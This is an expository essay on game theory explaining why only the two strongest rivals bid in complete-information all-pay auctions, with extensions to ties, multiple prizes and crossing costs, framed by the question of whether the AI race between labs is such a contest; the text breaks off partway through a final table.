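# Why only the strongest two bidders compete in all-pay auctions between unequal rivals, and whether the AI race is such a contest

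## Contests in which the losers also pay

An all-pay auction is a contest in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bid wins the prize for certain. Economists use it to model lobbying, research races, election campaigns and competition for promotion, because in all of these the losers cannot get back what they spent. The best-known result about all-pay auctions is that if the prize is worth more to some contestants than to others, and everyone knows by how much, only the two strongest ever spend anything, however many could enter.

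It is surprising that a third contestant only slightly weaker than the second never bids. Why does it stay out, and is the race to build the most capable AI systems a contest of this kind?

Commentators describe the AI race as a contest between two rivals but disagree on which two. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had described Anthropic as about level with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, identified the two rivals as the United States and China.

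Economists have also begun to model the AI race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes two firms, so it cannot show whether two is the right number. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses three labs in its main illustration and finds that each lab races harder when there are more of them, so long as the overall danger does not grow with their number. In an all-pay auction between unequal rivals, by contrast, adding a third lab weaker than the other two would change nothing. The prize may also differ, because the winner of an all-pay auction takes everything, whereas the economist Jason Furman thinks being first in AI will probably matter only in some areas, as reported in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026).

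### The rules and the payoffs

The Cato Institute's *Rent Seeking 101* describes a classroom version. A teacher offers $100 to the student who bids the most. Each student puts a cash bid in an envelope, and the teacher keeps all the envelopes. A student who bids $30 when somebody else bids $31 loses both the prize and the $30. The teacher sometimes makes a profit of $50 or more after handing over the $100.

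Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, write the same rules as payoffs. Let v be what the prize is worth to a bidder and x the amount of the bid. The bidder ends up with

- v − x, if x is the highest bid;
- −x, if somebody else bids more;
- v/m − x on average, if m bidders tie for the highest bid and chance decides among them.

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction the winner also gets v − x, but a loser gets zero. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a bidder offers 60. In the ordinary auction the bidder gains 40 or nothing, so even a bid with little chance of winning is worth making. In the all-pay auction the bidder gains 40 or loses 60, and needs a 60 percent chance of winning to break even. In general, an all-pay bid of x loses money on average unless its probability of winning is at least x/v. This gives weak bidders a reason to stay out that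 they do not have in an ordinary auction.

(A war of attrition is a close relative. There every loser pays its own bid, while the winner pays only the second-highest.)

The standard model also assumes that players care only about their average gain, so they are indifferent to risk. It further assumes complete information, meaning that every player knows every other player's valuation and costs. Players do not know each other's bids in advance, because they all bid at the same moment. A player is active if it makes a positive bid with positive probability.

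### Why skill counts as valuation

Contestants differ in ability and in how much they want to win. The model combines these into one number by division.

Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth $120 million to either of them, and the client will choose the design with the most quality points. Each point costs firm A $1 million and firm B $2 million. If the contract is worth W and a point costs c, a firm that buys x points gets W − cx if it wins and −cx if it loses. Dividing both payoffs by c gives W/c − x and −x, which are the payoffs of an all-pay auction in which the firm values the prize at W/c, or 120 points for A and 60 for B. Dividing by a positive constant changes only the units in which a firm measures its gains, so its best bid stays the same.

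A player's valuation is the worth of the prize to that player divided by its cost per unit of effort. Firm A therefore has a valuation of 120 and firm B a valuation of 60. A third firm, as efficient as A but with only $60 million to gain from the contract, would also have a valuation of 60 and would face the same decision as B. Neither could go above 60 points without losing money, even if sure to win. The players' valuations are written v1, v2, v3 and so on, from the strongest player down.

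Bids now measure effort rather than dollars, and thirty points of quality cost A $30 million but cost B $60 million. A weaker contestant can therefore spend more than a stronger one, so company accounts may not show who is ahead. The division works only if the cost per point is constant. If each point costs more than the last, a single number no longer describes the player.

### Why bidders must be unpredictable

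To work out how such bidders should behave, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. The simplest plan is a fixed bid (a "pure strategy"), but the all-pay auction has no equilibrium in which every bidder makes a fixed bid.

To see this, take two bidders with valuations of 100 and 60 and try every kind of pair:

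- One bids 30 and the other 20. The bidder of 20 is certain to lose and would save 20 by bidding nothing.
- One bids 30 and the other nothing. The bidder of 30 could win just as surely with a single cent.
- Both bid 20. Each wins half the time, and one more cent would turn that half chance into a certainty. The cent buys a gain of 50 for the stronger bidder and of 30 for the weaker.
- Both bid nothing. One cent takes the prize.

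There are no other cases. If the two bidders took turns responding, the bids would climb a cent at a time until they reached 60, where the weaker bidder would drop to zero. The stronger would then cut its bid to a cent, and the climb would begin again. In *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, Hillman and Samet (1987) make the same argument for any number of equal bidders and mention conjectures that such a contest had no equilibrium at all.

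An all-pay auction does have an equilibrium if bidders can randomize. A penalty kicker in football who always shoots left is easy to stop, so a good kicker mixes left and right. But the kicker will mix only if both sides produce goals at the same rate, since otherwise only the better side would be worth choosing. The goalkeeper keeps the two rates equal by mixing dives. Neither player can then gain by changing plan.

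A mixed strategy in an auction works in the same way, with a whole range of bids in place of two sides. It is a plan that draws the bid at random from a chosen distribution, and G(x) stands for the probability of bidding x or less. Against a single rival who bids according to G, a bid of x wins with probability G(x), so on average it brings in

v × G(x) − x.

In equilibrium, every bid a player uses must bring the same average payoff, and no other bid may bring more. Hillman and Samet prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, apart from technicalities about ties.

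In equilibrium, two bidders who both value the prize at 100 each choose a bid at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely, so that G(x) = x/100. A bid of 30 then wins 30 percent of the time, so it returns 30 on average, which equals the bid. Every other bid in that range also breaks even on average, while a bid above 100 is certain to win but loses money. Since no bid has a positive expected profit, neither bidder has a reason to deviate. The average bid is 50, so the two together spend 100 on average, the full value of the prize. In a single auction they may spend almost nothing or nearly 200, so the teacher's $50 profit does not by itself show that the students bid badly.

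Players spread their bids smoothly because a rival could exploit any positive amount they chose often. If a rival bid exactly 20 one time in ten, a bid of 20 would tie in those cases and win half of them, while a bid of 20.01 would win them all. The extra cent would raise the bidder's chance of winning by five percentage points, which is worth 5 when the prize is 100. Nobody would bid 20 or just below it against such a rival, so the rival could safely bid less. Zero is the one exception, and a player can choose it often because nobody can bid less.

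An equilibrium exists even when bids must be in whole dollars, because the auction then has a finite number of options, and John Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) worked out the whole-number version for two equal players and showed that the equilibrium approaches the even spread as the steps between bids get smaller.

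### The Tullock contest

In many real contests the biggest spender only has the best chance. A politician may have other reasons for choosing a winner, or may be a poor judge of who made the larger effort. The usual model for this case takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. In a Tullock contest a player's chance of winning is its effort raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all efforts raised to r. With two players who spend x and y, the first wins with probability

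x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest: how strongly the outcome follows effort. When r = 1 the chance of winning equals the share of total effort, and the contest is a lottery. Tullock (2005), in *The Rent-Seeking Society*, has the players buy as many tickets as they like, after which one ticket comes out of a hat. (The Cato teacher calls the envelope game a "Tullock lottery", which is confusing, as the highest bid there wins outright.)

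If one side spends 60 and the other 40, the larger spender wins 60 percent of the time when the exponent r is 1, about 69 percent when r is 2 and about 98 percent when r is 10. As r grows without bound, the larger spender's chance of winning approaches 100 percent, however small its lead. The all-pay auction is this limit, and Tullock suggested letting the exponent be infinite.

Fixed bids can be stable when decisiveness is low. In a lottery contest for a prize V, an extra dollar from the first player raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so the player gains by spending more until V × y/(x + y)² falls to 1. If the two players are equal, both stop at V/4. For other values of r, the same calculation gives rV/4 each. At r = 2 they spend the whole prize between them. At r = 3, with a prize of 100, the formula gives 75 each. Each player would win half the time and lose 25 on average, so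 either would do better to spend nothing. Above r = 2, therefore, two equal players have to randomize here too. Tullock wrote at length about these apparent cases of spending more than the prize is worth, but Baye and colleagues proved that in equilibrium the two players' average total never exceeds the value of the prize.

The choice between the two models affects who competes, because in a Tullock contest weaker players drop out only below a computable threshold. It also matters for AI, because Fudenberg and Koh's leading example uses a Tullock-type formula to divide profits between the two firms, so the one behind still earns something.

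### The puzzle of the missing lobbyists

These models came out of an argument about waste. In 1954 Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly cost the United States 0.1 percent of its national product. Tullock doubted that the figure was so low, and in 1967 he argued that Harberger had left out the resources firms use up in trying to obtain a monopoly. Anne Krueger named this behaviour rent seeking in 1974. A rent in this sense is income from a privilege, such as a licence or an import quota.

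Early writers mostly assumed that rent seekers together spend the full value of the privilege they seek. Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, a reprint of the 1980 paper that introduced his contest, objected that this need not be so. Hillman and Samet then studied the all-pay version with equal rivals and found that total spending does equal the value of the prize on average. Three equal bidders for a prize of 100 each tend to bid less than two would (half of their bids are below 25), but the total still averages 100, as it does for any number of bidders.

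That made the facts harder to explain. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) recounts that Tullock had concluded by 1972 that spending on rent seeking in the United States was an order of magnitude smaller than the benefits at stake. The evidence is thin because governments have little reason to publish data on rent seeking, and researchers have fallen back on signs such as the number of lawyers, golf courses and expensive restaurants in capital cities.

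Tullock looked for the answer in politics. Voters punish open handouts, so politicians disguise them, and a disguised handout is worth less to its recipients. A city that wants to favour its bus drivers runs half-empty buses instead of raising their pay. Most of the money goes on the buses, so the drivers have only a small prize to lobby for. He also pointed to free riding inside interest groups, whose members would each like the others to pay for the lobbying.

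Hillman and Samet suggested two possible answers: bidders may dislike risk, or taking part may require a minimum bid. Both reduce spending, but a modest minimum does not reduce it much. By their formulas, a minimum bid of 20 for a prize of 100 lowers average total spending to 96 with two bidders, and to about 80 with a very large number.

In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989), Hillman and Riley dropped the assumption that the rivals are equal. Contenders with low valuations then hold back, which Hillman and Riley offered as the reason so few parties lobby and spend so little relative to the prize. As Hillman and Ursprung put the result, only the two contenders with the highest valuations compete, and what they spend does not exceed the valuation of the weaker of the two. This explains the small number of lobbyists better than it explains the low spending. Any difference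 in valuations, however slight, keeps the third contender out, but spending would be as low as Tullock believed only if the second contender's valuation were a small fraction of the first's.

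## Why a third unequal bidder stays out

Hillman and Riley's theorem applies whenever the three strongest players have different valuations. As Baye and colleagues state it, if v1 is greater than v2 and v2 is greater than v3, the auction has exactly one equilibrium:

- Player 1 bids a random amount between 0 and v2, with every amount equally likely. In symbols, G1(x) = x/v2.
- Player 2 bids zero with probability (v1 − v2)/v1. The rest of the time it bids a random amount between 0 and v2, again with every amount equally likely. In symbols, G2(x) = (v1 − v2 + x)/v1.
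- Everybody else always bids zero.

On average, player 1 gains v1 − v2 and the others gain nothing. This holds for any number of players below player 3, even if some of them are tied.

In an auction where three players value the prize at $10, $8 and $5, Player 1 spreads its bids evenly from $0 to $8. Player 2 bids zero 20 percent of the time and otherwise spreads its bids evenly over the same range. Player 3 never bids.

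It is easy to check that this is an equilibrium. It takes longer to prove that there is no other, and Baye and colleagues did so in full in a working paper of 1990. (One sentence of that paper has player 1 rather than player 2 sometimes bidding zero. The formulas next to it are right, and the published version corrects the slip.)

### How the two active players bid

Player 1's average bid is 4, halfway between 0 and 8. Player 2 also averages 4 when it bids, but it bids only 80 percent of the time, so its overall average is 3.2. When both bid, each is equally likely to win. Player 2 therefore wins half of that 80 percent, or 40 percent of all auctions, and player 1 wins the other 60 percent. Player 1's average gain is 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2, and player 2's is 0.4 × 8 − 3.2 = 0.

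Neither player can do better by changing plan. If player 2 bids x, up to 8, it beats player 1 with probability x/8. The prize is worth 8 to player 2, so the bid wins x on average, which only covers its cost. If player 1 bids x, it beats player 2 with probability (2 + x)/10. The prize is worth 10 to player 1, so the bid wins 2 + x on average, a gain of 2 after paying x. Bidding above 8 costs more but doesn't raise either player's chance of winning.

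Player 2 gains nothing on average by taking part, but it would also gain nothing by staying out, so it has no reason to prefer either. It cannot always stay out in equilibrium, though. If it did, player 1 would cut its bid to a cent, and player 2 could then win the prize with two cents.

The formula for player 1's bids contains player 2's valuation but not player 1's own. If the prize became worth 100 to player 1 instead of 10, player 1 would still bid 4 on average, because its bids have to leave player 2 just breaking even, and player 2's valuation is still 8. Player 2 would now bid zero 92 percent of the time, so player 1 would win more often without bidding more. The average total of their bids would fall from 7.2 to 4.32.

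Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, write the average bids as v2/2 for player 1 and (v2/v1) × (v2/2) for player 2. Together these come to

(v2/2) × (1 + v2/v1),

which is always less than v2 and always more than half of it. The total is lowest, relative to v2, when player 1 is far ahead, and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, found that a politician who wants the largest total may do best to bar the strongest lobbyist.

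The formula also shows how unequal the players would have to be to explain Tullock's puzzle. For total spending to be only a tenth of the prize's value to player 1, player 2's valuation would have to be about 17 percent of player 1's. Some lobbying contests may be that lopsided, but that is a lot to assume about all of them.

If a prize is worth the same money to two players and they differ only in their costs, they spend the same amount on average, even though their average bids differ. In the earlier example of two firms with valuations of 120 and 60 quality points, firm A bids 30 points on average, at $1 million per point. Firm B bids nothing half the time and averages 15 points, at $2 million per point. Both therefore spend $30 million on average, although A wins three times out of four.

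In an ordinary open auction, where bidders call out rising offers, player 1 would win at a price of about 8 if the three valuations were 10, 8 and 5. Player 1 would gain 2, the same as in the all-pay auction, but the seller would receive 8 instead of the average of 7.2 from the all-pay bids. The other 0.8 is lost because the all-pay auction gives the prize in 40 percent of cases to player 2, who values it 2 less than player 1 does.

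### What a bid would bring the third player

Player 3 would have to beat both leaders, while player 2 has to beat only player 1. The leaders choose their bids independently, so player 3's chance of winning with a bid of x is G1(x) × G2(x). A bid of 4 beats player 1 half the time and player 2 60 percent of the time, so it beats both 30 percent of the time. Player 3 values the prize at 5, so its expected winnings are 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. It pays its bid of 4 whether or not it wins, so it would lose 2.5 on average.

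In general, for every dollar it bids, player 3 gets back

(v3/v2) × G2(x)

dollars on average. The fraction v3/v2 is below 1 because the prize is worth less to player 3 than to player 2. G2(x), the chance of beating player 2, is also below 1 for any bid short of v2. At a bid of 4 the two fractions are 0.625 and 0.6, and player 3 gets back 37.5 cents on the dollar. Player 1's bids already leave player 2 with nothing to spare, so a player with either of these handicaps must lose money, and player 3 has both.

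This explains why a contestant only slightly weaker than player 2 never bids. If player 3's valuation rises from 5 to 7.9, v3/v2 rises to almost 1, but player 3 still has an extra rival to beat. Hillman and Samet had noticed the same handicap among equal bidders, where a newcomer faces one more active rival than those already bidding do.

| Player 3's bid | Chance of beating player 1 | Chance of beating player 2 | Chance of beating both | Average gain if v3 = 5 | Average gain if v3 = 7.9 |
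|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 30% | 3.75% | −0.81 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 10% | −1.50 | −1.21 |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 30% | −2.50 | −1.63 |
| 6 | 75% | 80% | 60% | −3.00 | −1.26 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | −3.00 | −0.10 |

A weak player loses money on average even if it bids small amounts in the hope that both leaders bid little. Small bids lose less in total than large ones, but they return the least per dollar. Player 1 never bids zero, so a bid of 1 beats it only one time in eight, and in most of those cases player 2 has bid more than 1. To break even on a bid close to zero, player 3 would need a valuation of 40, four times player 1's. The valuation it would need falls as the bid rises, to 13.3 at a bid of 4 and to 8 at a bid of 8. Player 3's valuation is below 8 by assumption, so no positive bid breaks even.

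### Why there is no other equilibrium

We have shown that player 3 has no reason to bid if players 1 and 2 behave as described. There is also no other equilibrium in which all three bid and the leaders bid less. We can prove this by starting from an arbitrary equilibrium and working out what must be true of it. The proof below uses the same valuations of 10, 8 and 5, but its steps work for any three unequal valuations.

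No player bids more than its own valuation, so players 2 and 3 never bid above 8. Player 1 can therefore win for certain by bidding a cent more than 8, for a gain of 2 minus the cent. Player 1 has this option whatever the others plan, so in any equilibrium its average gain is at least 2.

Player 1 also never bids zero with positive probability. A bid of zero wins only if everyone else bids zero too and player 1 wins the draw. If this happened often enough to give player 1 an average gain of 2, player 1 would do better by bidding one cent, which would win all of those ties instead of a share of them.

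But player 1 must sometimes bid close to zero. Suppose its lowest bid were $3. A rival's bid between zero and $3 would certainly lose, so the rivals would bid either zero or more than $3. (They would not bid exactly $3 with positive probability, because no player concentrates its bids on a single positive amount.) Player 1's bid of $3 would then win only when all its rivals had bid zero, and a bid of one cent would win in those cases too, so player 1 would be wasting $2.99. The same argument rules out any other positive amount as its lowest bid.

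In equilibrium every bid a player uses brings the same average gain, so player 1's tiny bids must also bring at least 2. They cost almost nothing and the prize is worth 10, so they must win at least 20 percent of the time. They can win only when all the rivals bid zero or very nearly zero, so each rival must bid zero with positive probability. Player 1 always bids something, so a rival who bids zero always loses and gains nothing. The rival's other bids must bring the same average gain as its zero bids, so its overall average gain is zero.

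Player 2 gains nothing on average, and no bid can earn it a profit. This keeps player 3 out. Suppose player 3's highest bid were 4. Its average gain is also zero, so a bid of 4 would have to break even, which means winning 80 percent of the time. If player 2 bid 4, it would always beat player 3, who never bids higher, and it would beat player 1 as often as player 3 does with the same bid. Player 2 would therefore win at least 80 percent of the time, which is worth at least 6.4 to it, for a profit of at least 2.4. Since player 2 has no profitable bid, player 3's highest bid cannot be 4.

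Nothing depends on the number 4. Let s be player 3's highest bid and P its probability of winning with it. Breaking even requires v3 × P = s. Player 2 could bid s, win with probability P or more, and gain at least

v2 × P − s = (v2 − v3) × P,

which is positive if player 3 ever bids at all. The only way to avoid the contradiction is for player 3 never to make a positive bid. If there are further weak players, the same argument applies to whichever of them has the highest top bid. It fails if v2 and v3 are equal, because the profit (v2 − v3) × P is then zero, and tied players can both be active.

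The comparison must use player 3's highest bid, because player 3 cannot have bid more than that. If player 2 bid less, player 3 might outbid it, so player 2's chance of winning might be smaller than player 3's.

The same reasoning does not exclude player 2, even though player 1 is stronger. It excludes a player only if someone stronger gains nothing, and player 1 can gain 2. Player 2 never bids more than 8, so player 1 could bid 8 and win every time. Player 2 does gain nothing, so the reasoning excludes the remaining players, who are all weaker than player 2.

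With player 3 out, we only need to find the other two players' bid distributions. The top bid must be 8, because if neither player bid above 7, player 2 could bid slightly more than 7 and gain almost 1. The distributions also can't have gaps. If player 1 never bid between 3 and 5, player 2 would have no reason to bid there, since a bid of 3 would win as often as a bid of 4. Then neither would bid in that range, and whoever bid just above 5 would do better to bid 3 instead. Both players therefore bid across the whole range from 0 to 8.

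At a bid of 8, player 1 wins for certain and gains exactly 2, so all its other bids must bring 2 as well. All player 2's bids must bring 0. In symbols, for every x between 0 and v2,

v1 × G2(x) − x = v1 − v2

v2 × G1(x) − x = 0.

Solving for G2 and G1 gives the two formulas in the theorem. Setting x to zero in G2 gives (v1 − v2)/v1, the probability that player 2 bids nothing. Each step had only one possible result, so this is the only equilibrium.

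Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, uses the same comparison at the outsider's highest bid to prove a more general result, which covers auctions where losers pay only part of their bids. If losers paid 10 percent of their bids and the winner paid in full, player 1 would still gain 2 on average, player 2 would still gain nothing and player 3 would still stay out, although players 1 and 2 would spread their bids differently. The third player stays out as long as all losers pay the same positive share of their bids.

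### What the silent bidder still does

Player 3's valuation appears in neither formula. As long as it stays below 8, it has no effect on how the leaders bid, how often each wins or how much they spend. If it rises from 5 to 7.9, player 1 still bids 4 on average and player 2 still bids 3.2. Adding a hundred players with valuations of 7.9 would not change these figures either. The number of players entitled to bid is therefore a poor guide to how many will. At most two bid, and in one auction out of five only player 1 does, because player 2 bids nothing.

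A small change in strength near second place can replace one of the two contestants and change little else. If player 3's valuation rises further, from 7.9 to 8.1, it takes second place and bids 3.28 on average. The player with a valuation of 8, who used to bid 3.2 on average, stops bidding. Player 1's gain falls only from 2 to 1.9, and the average total rises only from 7.2 to about 7.3.

Player 3's valuation begins to matter when one of the two strongest bidders withdraws. Suppose player 2 drops out before the bidding and everybody knows it. Player 3 is then the second strongest bidder, so the theorem applies to valuations of 10 and 5. Player 1 spreads its bids from 0 to 5 and averages 2.5. Player 3 bids zero half the time and averages 1.25 overall. Player 3 wins a quarter of the auctions, and player 1's gain rises from 2 to 5.

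| Who remains | Average bid of the stronger player | Average bid of the weaker player | Average total | Average gain of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three (10, 8, 5) | 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Players 1 and 3 (10, 5) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Players 2 and 3 (8, 5) | 2.5 | 1.56 | 4.06 | 3 |
| Player 3 alone (5) | almost 0 | none | almost 0 | almost 5 |

In the first row the stronger player is player 1 and the weaker is player 2, since player 3 bids nothing.

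Although player 3 doesn't bid while players 1 and 2 are both bidding, it limits how much player 1 can gain from getting rid of player 2. Without player 3, player 1 would be the only bidder once player 2 had gone, so it could win with a cent and gain almost 10. If player 1 could pay player 2 to leave, the departure would be worth up to 8 to player 1 without player 3, but only 3 if player 3 were there with a valuation of 5. Raising player 3's valuation to 7.9 would change no bid while players 1 and 2 are both bidding, but it would reduce the value of player 2's departure to 0.1.

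Player 3 gains very little from being next in line. If either player 1 or player 2 withdraws, player 3 bids and sometimes wins, but it is then the weaker of two active players, and the weaker player gains nothing on average. Player 3 would therefore pay even a small fee to stay eligible only if it thought that both leaders might drop out.

If player 2 withdraws, player 3 can compete only after player 1 has learned of the withdrawal and lowered its bids. Suppose only player 3 finds out. Player 1 still spreads its bids evenly from 0 to 8, so a bid of 4 from player 3 would win half the time, bring in 2.5 on average and lose 1.5. Every other bid up to 8 would also return only five-eighths of the amount bid, so player 3 would still stay out. For the same reason, player 3 cannot take advantage of the 20 percent of auctions in which player 2 bids zero. Even if it knew in advance which auctions those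 were, player 1's bids would still be too high.

If player 1 instead withdrew secretly, player 2 would still bid zero 20 percent of the time, and nobody else would be bidding. If only player 3 knew about the withdrawal, it could bid one cent, win one auction in five and gain almost 1 on average.

If both leaders withdraw openly and no other rival remains, player 3 can win with the smallest possible bid and keep nearly the whole value of the prize. With a fourth player whose valuation is 3, player 3 would instead become the stronger of two active bidders. It would spread its bids from 0 to 3 and gain 2 on average, and the fourth player, who had previously stayed out, would bid 60 percent of the time.

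## What brings a third bidder back: ties, extra prizes and uneven costs

The argument that player 3 stays out fails if players 2 and 3 are exactly equal. The auction then has infinitely many equilibria instead of one, and player 3 bids in most of them.

### Exact ties

If three players value the prize at 2, 1 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which player 3 never bids and the other two bid as before. Player 1 spreads its bids evenly from 0 to 1, and player 2 bids zero half the time. Their average bids are 0.5 and 0.25, a total of 0.75. Player 3 can't gain by bidding, because it would have to beat both of them.

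In another equilibrium players 2 and 3 bid alike. Each bids zero with probability 1/√2, or about 71 percent of the time, and the distributions are

G2(x) = G3(x) = √((1 + x)/2)

G1(x) = x / √((1 + x)/2).

On average, player 1 now bids 0.448 and the other two bid 0.138 each. The total is (5 − 2√2)/3, or about 0.724, so the auction raises less money with three active players than with two.

Player 1 faces the same competition in both cases, because the chance that both weaker players bid less than x is G2(x) × G3(x) = (1 + x)/2, the same as the chance that player 2 alone bids less than x in the first equilibrium. But each weaker player has to beat the other as well as player 1, so player 1 can bid less and still leave them with no expected profit.

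Infinitely many other equilibria lie between these two. In each, player 3 bids either zero or above some minimum, which can be any number between 0 and 1. If the minimum is 0.5, player 3 bids zero 87 percent of the time and player 2 bids zero 58 percent of the time. The chance that players 2 and 3 both bid zero is one half, whatever the minimum.

Baye and colleagues proved that when one player is strongest and several tie for second place, any number of the tied players, from one to all, can be active. On average, the strongest player gains v1 − v2 and everyone else gains nothing. Players weaker than the tied group never bid. Total spending is highest when only one of the tied players is active and lowest when they all bid alike.

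An active player may still bid rarely. When players 2 and 3 use the same strategy, all three players make positive bids in only about 9 percent of auctions, and player 1 is the only bidder in half of all auctions.

If exactly two players tie for the highest valuation, the equilibrium is unique and nobody else bids. If three or more tie, there are again infinitely many equilibria, with anything from two to all of the tied players active. Suppose three players value the prize at 100. All three may use the same bidding strategy, or player 3 may stay out. In one equilibrium between these, player 3 bids zero half the time and otherwise bids more than 25, while players 1 and 2 each bid below 25 half the time. Player 3 then bids 29.2 on average and the others 35.4 each. These averages add up to 100, as they do in every equilibrium of this example.

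Player 3 has no reason to bid less than 25 in that case. A bid of 10 would beat each rival 20 percent of the time but both only 4 percent of the time, so it would bring in 4 on average and cost 10. Hillman and Samet had already found the equilibria in which some of the equal players never bid, but they thought the only other equilibrium was the one in which all the players bid alike.

Other economists had treated two contestants as the general rule. Arye Hillman's 1988 book on protectionism modelled a contest between one strong player and several weaker, equally matched ones, and concluded that only two would take part. Magee, Brock and Young, in a 1989 book on trade policy, called "two-ness" a general property of political contests. Baye and colleagues corrected Hillman's claim and offered their theorem as a caveat to the claim about two-ness.

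Their own example is a contest between a consumer group and several firms that want a monopoly. In it, the monopoly would earn a profit of 1 but cost consumers 2, because consumers would also lose the benefit of purchases they no longer make, which is the loss Harberger had measured. So the consumer group values winning at 2 and each firm values it at 1. If only one firm lobbies, the monopoly goes ahead 25 percent of the time. If two firms lobby and use the same bidding strategy, it goes ahead 27.6 percent of the time. A corrupt regulator who pockets the payments would prefer a single firm, since the expected total is then 0.75 instead of 0.724. Society is better off with one firm too, unless all the money spent on lobbying is wasted, in which case the extra spending with one firm exactly cancels the benefit of fewer monopolies.

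These equilibria require an exact tie. Siegel (2008), in *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, notes that a slight change in the valuations removes all but one of them. For example, if the valuations change from 2, 1 and 1 to 2, 1.001 and 1, player 3 is certain to stay out. If the valuations are random, as in *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025), an exact tie has probability zero and exactly two players are active.

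Some ties arise for a reason, however. The firms in the lobbying example all want the same monopoly profit, so they are equal if they are equally good at lobbying. But a small difference in skill would restore the two-bidder result, and an outsider would find it hard to rule one out.

### Several prizes

A second prize brings a third player back without any tie. Siegel studied contests in which each player chooses a score and the m highest scores each win one of m identical prizes. A player's reach is the highest score it could choose without losing money if it were certain to win. The marginal player is the one with the (m + 1)th highest reach, which is the second strongest player when there is one prize and the third strongest when there are two.

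In an all-pay auction, a player's reach equals its valuation. With two prizes and valuations of 10, 8 and 5, player 3 is the marginal player and has a reach of 5.

Siegel's payoff theorem gives each player's average gain without the need to work out how anyone bids. Siegel defines a player's power as what it would gain by winning for certain with a score equal to the marginal player's reach. In equilibrium, a player's average gain equals its power, or zero if its power is negative. In the example, players 1, 2 and 3 gain 5, 3 and 0. With only one prize, the marginal player's reach would be 8, so the gains would be 2, 0 and 0, as in the two-bidder result. The theorem requires that only the marginal player has a power of exactly zero, so no other player can have the same reach, and that the marginal player's costs are still rising just below its reach.

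The proof is short enough to follow with two prizes and the same three players:

- Player 3 never bids more than 5. If player 1 bids a cent more than 5, only player 2 can outbid it, so player 1 is sure of a prize. It can therefore count on a gain of 5, less the cent. In the same way, player 2 can count on 3.
- Somebody must gain nothing. Whoever makes the lowest bid that any of the three ever uses is sure to finish last with it, and so wins nothing. All of that player's bids bring the same average gain, so its overall gain is zero. Players 1 and 2 have positive gains, so this must be player 3.
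- Players 1 and 2 must sometimes bid close to 5. If player 1 always stopped at 4, player 3 could win a prize for certain by bidding slightly more than 4, and would make a profit. With a bid of 5, player 1 cannot gain more than 10 − 5 and player 2 cannot gain more than 8 − 5.

Player 3 has to be active, just as player 2 does when there is one prize, because otherwise the others would bid next to nothing. A fourth player with a valuation of 4.9 would stay out because someone slightly stronger already gains nothing, which is also why player 3 stayed out when there was one prize.

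In general, with m prizes and strictly ordered costs, exactly m + 1 players are active, so a single prize leaves two active bidders. Costs are strictly ordered if, at every score, the marginal player's cost as a fraction of the prize's value to that player is lower than the same fraction for any weaker player.

*Constructing Equilibria* also contains a method for finding the bids. (Clark and Riis had described the equilibrium for several prizes in 1998, but Siegel found a mistake in their proof that it was the only one, and supplied a correct proof.) Applied to valuations of 10, 8 and 5, the method gives these results:

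| | Average bid, one prize | Average bid, two prizes | Chance of a prize, one prize | Chance of a prize, two prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 4 | 3.67 | 60% | 87% |
| Player 2 | 3.2 | 3.03 | 40% | 75% |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1.90 | 0% | 38% |
| Total | 7.2 | 8.60 | 100% | 200% |

Doubling the number of prizes raises total spending by only about a fifth. The two strongest players bid less because they now need to outbid player 3 rather than each other. With two prizes, player 1 always bids at least 1, and player 3 bids nothing 37.5 percent of the time.

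### Costs that cross

With one prize and no ties, a third player can still compete if it is better than the others at low scores and worse at high ones. In Siegel's example, three firms lobby for a monopoly. Firms 1 and 2 are the better lobbyists, but firm 3 has a reputation or earlier investments that let it spend less than they do to reach a low score.

Siegel draws the costs as curves. To put numbers on them, suppose the monopoly is worth 100 to any of the firms and the official awards it to the firm with the most points of influence:

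- Firm 1 pays 0.8 per point, so its reach is 125 points.
- Firm 2 pays 1 per point, so its reach is 100 points.
- Firm 3 pays 0.1 per point for the first 50 points and 3 per point after that, so its reach is about 82 points.

Firm 2 is the marginal player. The payoff theorem implies that, on average, firm 1 gains 20 and the others gain nothing. Firm 1 would also gain 20 if it won for certain with 100 points.

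Suppose firm 3 stayed out. Firms 1 and 2 would behave like the two bidders in the basic model, and a score of 50 would beat firm 1 half the time and firm 2 60 percent of the time. Firm 3 could therefore score 50 and win 30 percent of the time, which would be worth 30 and cost only 5. But by the theorem, firm 3's average gain is zero in every equilibrium, so there is no equilibrium in which it stays out. More generally, if another player could profit by joining when the first m + 1 players bid as they would on their own, every equilibrium has at least m + 2 active players.

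Firm 3 gains nothing because the other firms adjust. In an equilibrium with these costs, firm 3 spends nothing 28 percent of the time and otherwise spreads its scores evenly between 0 and about 63 points. Firm 1 rarely scores below 50 points, so when firm 3 scores 50, it wins only 5 percent of the time, which just covers its cost of 5. Firm 2 spends nothing 71 percent of the time and otherwise scores above 63 points, where firm 3 never competes.

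| | Average spending without firm 3 | Average spending with firm 3 | Chance of winning without firm 3 | Chance of winning with firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 40 | 50.9 | 60% | 71% |
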